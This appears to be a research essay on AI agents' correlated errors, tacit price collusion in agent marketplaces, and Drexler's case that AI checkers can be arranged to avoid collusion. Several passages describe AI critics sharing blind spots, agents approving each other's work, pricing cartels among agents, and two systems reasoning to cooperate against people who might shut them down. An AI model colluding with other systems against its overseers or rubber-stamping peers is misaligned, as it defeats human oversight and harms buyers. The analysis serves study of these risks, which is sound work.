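Developers can duplicate a trained model at little cost, so a single model may run as millions of agents. Agents from different developers may also be more alike than their names suggest. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured this on multiple-choice questions. Accurate models agree often simply because both are right, so their score removes the agreement one would expect by chance:

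similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Suppose two models each answer 80 percent of four-option questions correctly. If their errors were independent and they picked wrong options at random, they would agree about 65 percent of the time. If they actually agree 75 percent of the time, the score is about 0.28. The researchers' version also uses the probability each model assigns to every option.

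In one study, researchers divided 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with other developers' models in the same group. The more accurate models made more similar mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found the same trend with a simpler measure. On one set of questions with three wrong options each, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with about 33 percent by chance.

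Similarity can lead one model to favour another without any strategy. Goel and colleagues asked nine models to judge whether free-text answers from 39 models were correct, without showing them the solutions. All the judges gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves, even after the researchers allowed for accuracy. One judge from the Qwen family, for instance, marked 71 percent of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct, but 67 percent of those from a more accurate Llama model. A judge that shares a misconception with the model it is judging will approve answers based on it. The judges gained nothing by favouring similar models, and those models had no way to reciprocate.

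Outsiders can suffer from this kind of similarity too. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 firms that each picked a language model at random to rank job applicants and interviewed the top quarter. About 20 percent of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with the roughly 0.3 percent expected if the rankings had been independent. Some of this agreement is reasonable, because all the firms had the same job description and some applicants were less suitable. But applying elsewhere doesn't help an applicant whom the models misjudge in the same way.

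### How much of the similarity is real?

Models may fail on the same questions because those questions are hard, rather than because the models think alike. Suppose two models each get 90 percent of easy questions and 50 percent of hard ones right, with no connection between their errors within either group. If half the questions are easy, each model is 70 percent accurate overall. Ignoring difficulty, we would expect both to be right or both wrong on 58 percent of questions, but the actual figure is 66 percent. Question difficulty accounts for the whole gap, which would look like a similarity between the models.

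Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, corrected for this with a formula from educational testing:

probability that model j gets item i right = Φ(aᵢθⱼ + dᵢ)

Here θⱼ is the model's ability, dᵢ is how easy the item is, aᵢ is how well the item separates stronger models from weaker ones, and Φ turns the result into a probability. The correction treats each answer option as an item, so it also covers wrong answers that models are especially likely to choose. Most of the excess agreement then disappeared, and for some pairs it became slightly negative.

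This doesn't settle the matter, because the researchers had to estimate difficulty from the models' own answers. If all the models get certain questions wrong because of a shared weakness, those questions will look hard. When Jo and colleagues analysed only OpenAI's models, the models appeared unrelated, and the similarity emerged only as they added other companies' models. They conclude that they can't yet tell whether the models in their main dataset are independent or so alike that the method can't detect their similarity. Goel and colleagues found only slightly more similarity on harder questions and doubt that difficulty explains their trend.

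Forecasting has a related problem. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compares predictions by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes-or-no questions and reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between their errors. But it calculates each error as the predicted probability minus the outcome, which is the same for every model, so a forecaster who always says 30 percent and one who always says 60 percent would have perfectly correlated errors. The paper also acknowledges that some of the models may have seen the answers during training.

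When one model checks another, shared failures are a problem whatever their cause, but the solution depends on the cause. A checker with different training could help if the models share a blind spot. If the questions are simply hard, better evidence or a human expert would probably help more.

### Acting together without a strategy

Copies of a model can act together because they respond to the same information in the same way. Suppose thousands of copies of a purchasing agent read a mistaken report that a medicine will soon run out, and each places a large order. Their combined orders could cause the shortage, and patients whose pharmacies didn't order early would go without the medicine. No copy needs to consider what the others will do or punish one that orders less.

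This would not count as collusion under Harrington's definition, because there is no reward-punishment strategy, or under a definition that requires communication. The harm-based definition by Foxabbott and colleagues would count it only if the buyers of the medicine ended up better off than if they had all ordered normally. They might not, since their orders would drive up the price. The result can be just as bad for outsiders as a deliberate scheme, but leniency, limits on messages and fines for colluding would not help prevent it. Limits on order sizes would work better, as would using several models that don't all make the same mistake.

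Copies could also cooperate deliberately, if each reasons that the others will choose as it does. Their orders might look the same as if each had merely responded to the report. An experiment could distinguish the two cases by telling some agents that all the other buyers use different software. Only agents that were counting on their copies to choose as they did should then change their orders.

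### Drexler's case that collusion is avoidable

In *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, the researcher Eric Drexler argues that people can arrange AI systems so that deceptive collusion would be a losing strategy, even if people can't trust any one of the systems. He is answering a common objection to using some AI systems to check others, which is that systems smarter than people would collude against people. The piece restates part of his earlier report *Reframing Superintelligence*, with comments from 2025.

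Drexler's conditions are roughly the reverse of the economists' list. Collusion becomes harder when there are many systems, when a single defector can spoil the scheme, and when the systems have different histories and conflicting objectives. It is also harder when they can communicate only through a few channels, when each makes a single decision without seeing the others' conduct, and when they don't share knowledge of the situation.

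Several systems might compete to propose plans for protecting a power grid, for example, while others with different training look for flaws. People would choose a plan with advice from AI systems, specialised agents would carry it out, and others would monitor the work and report to people. A critic would see one plan at a time and have no record of earlier ones, so it couldn't trade favours with a proposer over time. Drexler thinks developers would want most of these features anyway, because competing proposals and varied critics produce better answers.

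The pricing experiments give Drexler's conditions some support. Prices tended to fall as more sellers joined the market and when sellers couldn't see their rivals' prices. The evidence on diversity is less encouraging, since some mixed groups of models kept prices higher than the same models did when competing only with copies of themselves. However, those sellers all pursued profit, while the AI critics in Drexler's proposal would have a reason to expose the AI proposers.

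The benefit of having many critics depends heavily on how independent their errors are. Suppose each of five critics misses a dangerous flaw 20 percent of the time. If their errors are independent, all five will miss it about 0.03 percent of the time. If they behave as a single critic in one case out of ten, all five will miss it about 2 percent of the time, more than sixty times as often. The evidence that AI systems make similar mistakes is therefore a serious problem for this approach, even if the systems never try to collude.

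Adding critics also produces more false alarms. If each of 20 critics independently objects to 5 percent of good plans, about 64 percent of good plans will draw at least one objection. Someone has to decide which objections are right, and the plans may be too complicated for people to judge. The operator might respond by requiring several objections before stopping a plan, but that would give up the advantage of needing only one honest critic.

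A deeper objection is that very capable systems may find ways to cooperate that their designers didn't foresee. Conflicting objectives rule this out only if one system's gain is always the other's loss, because then no deal can benefit both. Suppose two systems each want control of the same resources, and people might shut both down. Each would prefer an even chance of getting the resources to no chance, so they have a reason to cooperate against the people. With only two systems, as in proposals where two AIs debate in front of a human judge, one such deal would be enough for collusion.

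Part of Drexler's answer is that AI systems don't need lasting goals of their own. A system can answer a question about a power grid without them, and he sees no need to package advanced capabilities as a single entity that has them. This is a persuasive reason to build systems without such goals. But companies may also build agents that remember past work and pursue long projects, because customers want them, and this would restore some of the conditions that help collusion. Drexler's argument is best read as a claim that safe arrangements are possible. An example of agents that collude would not refute it, but it also doesn't show that any particular group of agents is safe.

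A more recent argument also relies on diversity. King's College London's *Researchers argue for diversity over control in AI development* (2026) describes researchers' claim that perfect alignment is mathematically impossible and their proposal to manage misalignment instead, using a varied ecosystem of AI systems that balance and correct one another. For this to work, the systems would have to make different mistakes, not just come from different vendors.

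### Two opposite mistakes

The pricing results do not prove that AI agents will conspire against people. Many of the high prices arose without any plan or threat, and some models competed under the same instructions that led others to charge more. Much of agents' work also lacks the conditions that made coordination easy in the simulated markets. And a company whose own agents work against it has the motive and the means to intervene.

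The results are still relevant outside toy markets. Agents in the checking game came to approve each other's work even though the game had no prices or competing firms. The simplest markets also leave out constant communication and shared blind spots, which could make harmful joint conduct more likely elsewhere. The comparison has to be made job by job. Two agents that approve each other's expense claims every day for a year have much more in common with rival sellers than two agents that write one report together and then lose their memory.

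## Will AI agents that trade with each other collude?

As of late 2026, AI agents help people shop and help sellers run their stores, but a person usually confirms each purchase or price change. *Agentic AI and consumers* (2026), a March review by the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), describes most deployments as narrow and cautious. Shoppers mainly use customer-service agents, or early shopping agents that compare products and take simple steps with the user's confirmation. Whether trading agents will collude therefore depends partly on how much of this checking people give up. It also depends on marketplace rules, which determine who sees which prices and which sellers appear first in a search.

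### What people let agents do

The CMA and three other UK regulators work together in the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF). According to the law firm Ashurst, the DRCF's *The Future of Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes five levels of autonomy (tool, assistant, operator, collaborator and autonomous actor) and treats the top two as largely theoretical. Lewis Silkin's *The DRCF's quiet warning to businesses on agentic AI* (2026) notes that the same paper describes agents fixing prices and colluding, though so far only in simulations.

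Company figures make shopping agents look more advanced than this, but they don't show how many purchases an agent completed alone. *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets* (Affonso, 2026) cites reports that ChatGPT's shopping features are available to over 700 million weekly users and that 250 million customers have used Amazon's assistant, Rufus.

Anthropic's design for retailers, released around the start of September 2026, keeps a person in charge of both buying and pricing. According to Anthropic's *Commerce agent*, the shopping agent can fill a cart but cannot place an order or move money. A second agent helps the people who run the store and can recommend price changes. Software checks each proposed change against limits, such as a maximum price move, and a person must approve the change outside the conversation before it takes effect. NVIDIA's rival design, *Agentic Commerce*,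 includes an agent that makes promotional offers in real time under the merchant's authority, which would leave little time for a person to check each one.

Having a person approve each price change is a weak safeguard against tacit collusion, because that person works for the seller. To them, a proposal to follow a rival's price rise, with a preview of the higher margin, looks like good advice. Limiting the size of each change doesn't help much either. An agent that could raise its price by at most 5 percent at a time would need only six approved changes to go from the Nash price of 1.47 in the two-firm experiments to the monopoly price of about 1.93. Approval is more useful afterwards, because it leaves a record of each change and a person whom investigators can question.

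A shopping agent's effect on prices also depends on whom it works for. The agent in Anthropic's design runs inside a retailer's own app and searches only that retailer's catalogue. Anthropic's *Building commerce agents with Claude* promotes it to retailers by claiming that some have seen carts up to 35 percent larger. Such an agent may help shoppers, but it won't send them to a cheaper shop. Only an agent that searches across sellers can put pressure on their prices.

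### Sellers' agents that keep prices high

The CMA's *AI and collusion* (2026) lists four ways algorithms can raise prices, based on work by the legal scholars Ariel Ezrachi and Maurice Stucke. Sellers can use software to carry out an agreement, exchange information through a shared algorithm, or use programs that respond predictably to rivals. Independent programs may also learn to coordinate without anyone intending it. Experiments with language-model agents have produced high prices both with and without messages between agents. The cartels in Vending-Bench Arena are one example of high prices, but other agents competed under similar instructions.

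Trade between agents changes what sellers can observe. On a public website, every seller can see its rivals' prices. If buyers' agents request quotes by message, a seller can offer one buyer a discount that its rivals don't see, much as in a sealed-bid auction. Secret discounts make a cartel less stable. But a buyer's agent reveals the discount if it mentions the lower offer when bargaining with another seller, and sellers could run their own shopping agents to collect rivals' quotes.

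The cost of running a language model may also push some sellers towards competition. Bichler and colleagues point out that asking a model for every price is expensive, especially when the goods are cheap. So a seller of phone cases might use an agent that reads a summary and updates its prices only occasionally. In their experiments, agents of this kind priced competitively against copies of themselves. Cutting this cost wouldn't guarantee low prices, however, because a summary agent that acted every period settled at high prices alongside a different kind of agent.

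### Buyers' agents that hold prices down

Buyers can also collude, by refusing to outbid each other. Experiments have concentrated on sellers, so there is much less evidence about collusion among buyers. Copyright licensing is a possible example. Jurcys and Fenwick (2026), in *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance*, propose that AI agents negotiate on behalf of creators and the people who want to use their work. They count about 280 licensing deals between rights holders and AI companies by April 2026, and suggest that agents could make bargaining cheap enough for individual creators too. They also warn that the agents might collude.

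Suppose 100 photographers each have an archive worth $100 to an AI company. Licensing it would cost them other sales worth between $0 and $100, spread evenly across the group. If the companies' agents compete for each archive, the price rises to $100, nearly everyone sells, and the photographers gain a total of about $5,000. If the agents all refuse to pay more than $50, only half the photographers sell. Their total gain falls to $1,250, and the companies gain $2,500. The remaining $1,250 is lost because half the archives go unlicensed.

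Each company would be tempted to offer $51 and win every archive for sale at that price, so the agents would need a reason not to. They might have agreed to keep offers low, they might expect retaliation if they bid more, or they might all run on the same model and so make the same opening offer and rarely raise it. A photographer would see only similar low offers and couldn't tell which reason explained them.

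Joint buying can also benefit consumers. If the agents of thousands of households negotiated as a group with one of three energy suppliers, they might get a price closer to the competitive level. A rule that stopped all cooperation between buyers' agents would also prevent this.

### A platform and its sellers

A marketplace and its sellers don't compete with each other, but both can profit from the weaknesses of shopping agents. Affonso calls the result vertical tacit collusion, because the participants occupy different levels of the market. The simulation has six sellers, a platform that ranks their products, and a shopping agent that chooses one product for the buyer. The shopping agent is a formula and not a live language model. It gives each product a score:

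score = 0.15 × quality − 0.30 × price + bias

The bias term adds 0.90 for a place in the top three, another 0.40 for first place, and 1.20 for a badge such as "Top Pick". It also rewards descriptions written to appeal to AI, and more so near the top of the list. The agent's probability of choosing product i is

exp(scoreᵢ) / Σₖ exp(scoreₖ)

Affonso chose the size of the position effects to match tests of real models. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4 picked a product from the top half of the list 77 percent of the time.

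The platform and the sellers are Q-learners. The platform chooses how much its ranking depends on sellers' payments rather than on quality, and which products get badges. Sellers choose how much to pay for a good position and how aggressively to rewrite their descriptions. Consumer surplus is the quality of the chosen product minus its price. Affonso ran each version 100 times.

| Who learns | Consumer surplus | Change |
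|---|---|---|
| Nobody, and the platform ranks by quality | 0.303 | |
| Sellers only | 0.333 | +9.6% |
| Platform only | 0.222 | −27.0% |
| Platform and sellers | 0.191 | −37.1% |

When everyone learned, buyers lost 19.7 percentage points more than the 17.4 percent they would have lost if the separate effects had added up. Affonso's explanation is that whether sellers' tricks harm buyers depends on how the platform ranks products. If it ranks them by quality, the best products get the positions where a persuasive description works best, so the tricks steer the agent towards good products. But a poor product can buy one of those positions if the ranking depends on payments. With the platform's rule held fixed, sellers' learning helped buyers when payments had a weight of 0.67 or less in the ranking, and harmed them severely at a weight of 1. Affonso tested no weights between 0.67 and 1, so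 the change may be more gradual than the paper suggests.

The published formulas cast doubt on these figures. In the version where only the platform learns, sellers never pay for position. The platform's only income is a share of payments for position, so it earns nothing whatever it does and has no profit to learn from. The 27 percent loss may therefore come from arbitrary rankings, which would make the extra loss from joint learning hard to interpret.

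The other doubt is that buyers do well in the honest market largely because the agent's bias steers it to whatever the platform ranks first. Moving from fourth place to first adds 1.30 to a product's score, while the best and worst products differ by only about 0.05 in the part of the score that depends on quality and price. Without any biases, this agent would choose almost at random, and consumer surplus would be about 0.14, lower than when the platform and sellers both exploit the agent. Affonso found that removing the biases almost eliminated the extra loss from joint learning, but to serve buyers well, the agent would also have to give quality and price much more weight.

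"Collusion" isn't a very good name for this result. Affonso reports that sellers' profits fall because they spend money competing for position. The harm-based definition by Foxabbott and colleagues requires at least two colluding agents to gain, so it wouldn't cover the platform and its sellers. The result also doesn't require anyone to threaten or reward anyone else. But buyers can still lose, and a search for secret agreements would find none.

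Affonso suggests making platforms liable for designs that exploit shopping agents, testing the agents' resistance to manipulation, and stopping any one company from controlling the marketplace, its ranking and the shopping agent all at once. A real platform may have more reason to rank honestly than the simulated one, which never loses customers it disappoints.

### Many firms, one model

If competing shops rent the same pricing model, the legal question is whether it passes information between them. The CMA warns that a firm may break the law by using a price recommendation that it can reasonably expect to draw on a competitor's confidential data, even if nobody has told the firm that it does. Separate copies of a model don't exchange information this way if the only private data each copy receives is its own shop's.

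Such copies could still raise prices together. Suppose four hotels use the same model and its developer releases a new version that starts from higher prices. All four might raise their prices in the same week without exchanging any information. An investigator could check whether hotels that used other models raised their prices too. But sharing a model doesn't by itself lead to high prices, since some of Lee's single-model markets ended near the Nash price.

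A shared model can also make buyers vulnerable. Affonso points out that people differ in what persuades them, whereas copies of one shopping agent tend to respond in the same way. If a seller finds a phrase that makes the agent more likely to buy, it can use that phrase on millions of customers' agents. Buyers would be better protected if they used several agents with different weaknesses.

### Will buyers' agents keep prices down?

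The most hopeful prediction about agent commerce is that buyers' agents will compare every offer. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) tested how well language models do this in a marketplace built by Microsoft. Up to 100 agents acted for customers and 300 for businesses, which were either restaurants or building contractors. Each customer wanted particular items and amenities, such as a crispy flautas plate with outdoor seating and live music. The customer's agent had to search for businesses, message them, get offers and pay for one. An order that missed any requirement was worth nothing to the customer.

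When a perfect search tool supplied the three best matches, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible result for customers. With an ordinary text search, the leading commercial models still did better than a simple rule of choosing the cheapest place with the right menu, regardless of amenities.

When Bansal and colleagues gave the agents 100 search results instead of 3, customers' total gains fell by 4.3 percent with GPT-4o, 44 percent with GPT-5 on minimal reasoning, and 65.4 percent with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a small fraction of the businesses. Gemini 2.5 Flash contacted all of them, but its choices didn't improve. All the models strongly favoured the first offer they received, so replying quickly gave a business 10 to 30 times the advantage of making a better offer.

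The experiment didn't test for collusion, and newer models may compare offers better. But it shows that competition among 300 sellers can be much weaker than one would expect. If an agent accepts the first adequate offer, a seller gains more from replying faster than from lowering its price. If the ranking always puts the same three sellers first, those three compete with each other repeatedly, and the other 297 hardly affect their prices. Varying which three sellers come first would make it harder for any small group to keep prices high.

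Even perfect comparison wouldn't necessarily break up a cartel. Suppose three sellers can earn $10 from each of 300 customers. At the high price, each earns $1,000 per period. If every customer's agent compares offers, a seller that cuts its price slightly earns almost $3,000 once, and then nothing if the others respond by competing as hard as they can. If only half the agents compare, the cut brings in about $2,000. Afterwards the seller can still earn $500 per period from the 50 customers who take its offer without looking elsewhere. Comparison makes the price cut more tempting, but it also makes the price war more costly. In both cases, holding the high price is worthwhile when

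δ ≥ 2/3

where δ is the discount factor. Comparison therefore lowers prices if the sellers compete, but in this example it doesn't change how patient they need to be to collude. It would help more against agents that keep prices high without any real threat, because a seller that tried a lower price would quickly see how much it gained.

Easy entry is a more dependable check on collusion. A new seller with its own agent can undercut an established group if buyers' agents can find it. This is why the CMA wants people to be able to move their data and preferences between agents, and wants agents to work across different companies' services. A shopping agent that works only inside one marketplace can't take customers to a cheaper one.

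One-off deals protect buyers from collusion less than they seem to, because collusion depends on the relationship between sellers. A household may buy one washing machine in ten years, but the sellers compete with each other every day. Using a variety of AI models doesn't guarantee protection either. The CMA cites Keppo and colleagues' finding that more varied agents collude less, but Lee found that some mixed markets had higher prices than the same models produced when they weren't mixed.

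### Penalties and informers

Most methods used against human cartels have some equivalent for AI agents. Idowu and colleagues list penalties that a marketplace could impose directly: a lower score during training, the loss of messages or memory, or temporary or permanent exclusion. They describe an experiment by Chica and colleagues in which Q-learning platforms were penalised for charging more than the market average. Collusion fell almost to zero as the penalty increased. This rule discourages a firm from raising its price first, but it wouldn't punish rivals that all charge the same high price. It could also penalise a seller whose costs have gone up.

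The CMA can already fine a firm up to 10 percent of its annual turnover if its conduct amounts to an agreement or a concerted practice. It may also be able to address coordination, including tacit collusion, through a market investigation, without having to establish whether firms had an understanding.

Leniency programmes break up human cartels by rewarding the first member to confess. In March 2026 the CMA said it had extended leniency to firms that exchange sensitive information through a shared algorithm, and that it offers rewards of up to £250,000 to people who report cartels. These offers can't help if neither the agent nor its owner has detected the coordination.

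Idowu and colleagues describe a version by Banerjee that doesn't require a confession. A marketplace guarantees the income of the first seller to cut its price, but pays only if rivals respond by cutting theirs. In Lee's four-firm market, the best cut raises a firm's profit from 0.20 to about 0.36 for one period, and retaliation then reduces it to 0.08. If the marketplace topped that profit up to 0.20, the cut would always be profitable and the threat of retaliation would no longer deter it. In theory, prices then return to the competitive level and the marketplace never has to pay anything.

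Rivals also cut their prices in ordinary competition, so the marketplace might pay for normal price wars. Sellers could take turns starting price wars to collect the guarantee. The scheme would also do little about agents that keep prices high without threatening each other, unless those agents understood the guarantee and decided to try a lower price.

A marketplace could instead use agents to report suspicious conduct by other agents, but false alarms would be a serious problem. Suppose 10 of 1,000 markets are collusive, and an informer reports 90 percent of those but also 5 percent of the competitive ones. Only 9 of its roughly 59 reports would be correct. The reports would be useful for choosing which markets to audit, but too unreliable to justify a penalty.

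### Audits and market design

Audits may carry over to AI agents better than leniency, because software leaves detailed records and investigators can rerun it. Idowu and colleagues recommend logging messages, prices and changes to memory, and replaying past events under different conditions. An auditor could replay a week of trading with one rival's price lowered and see how the agent responds. They also recommend some random audits, so that an agent can't behave well only when it expects an inspection. The CMA says it is already screening markets for algorithmic collusion. It suggests that firms test how their agents respond to different wording and consider adding explicit instructions not to collude, although these have had mixed results in experiments.

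A marketplace can try to prevent collusion by hiding competitors' prices, publishing them late or only as averages, or changing the names under which agents trade. But buyers need much of the same information. If a shopping agent can see every current price, a seller can use such an agent to see them too. Sealed quotes avoid this, but buyers' agents then have to ask each seller separately, which most models in Magentic Marketplace did poorly.

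These remedies can also conflict. Changing agents' names makes it harder for them to form lasting partnerships, but a marketplace can't exclude a repeat offender that it doesn't recognise. To solve this, the marketplace could give agents temporary public names and keep a private record of the firms behind them. Penalties would then apply to the firm even if it altered or replaced its model.

Responsibility is harder to settle. Idowu and colleagues note that an audit may reveal a collusive outcome without showing which agent, component or training decision caused it. The CMA holds that businesses remain responsible for pricing decisions that AI systems shape, and that suppliers of pricing services can also be liable, for instance if they pass sensitive information between rivals. This gives a shop a reason to test its agent. But if prices rose because a developer updated the model, a small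 shop might have had no practical way to foresee the increase, and the developer could fix the fault for every customer at once.

### Designing an economy for agents

*Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) argues that people should design agent markets deliberately instead of letting them grow by accident. It calls a market permeable if what happens in it readily affects the human economy. In a sealed market, agents might trade only computing time or a currency that nobody can exchange for money, so a cartel would do little damage outside. But an agent that buys groceries has to spend real money, and Tomašev and colleagues expect the agent economy to become highly permeable if nobody intervenes. A sealed market would still be a good place to test agents before letting them trade with the public.

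They also propose using auctions to divide scarce resources, perhaps with equal budgets so that agents for richer people can't outbid the rest. But equal budgets wouldn't prevent collusion. If two agents each want two blocks of computing time, each can bid for only one and leave the other to its rival. Both would then pay very little and have more left for later auctions, where they could outbid agents that had competed honestly.
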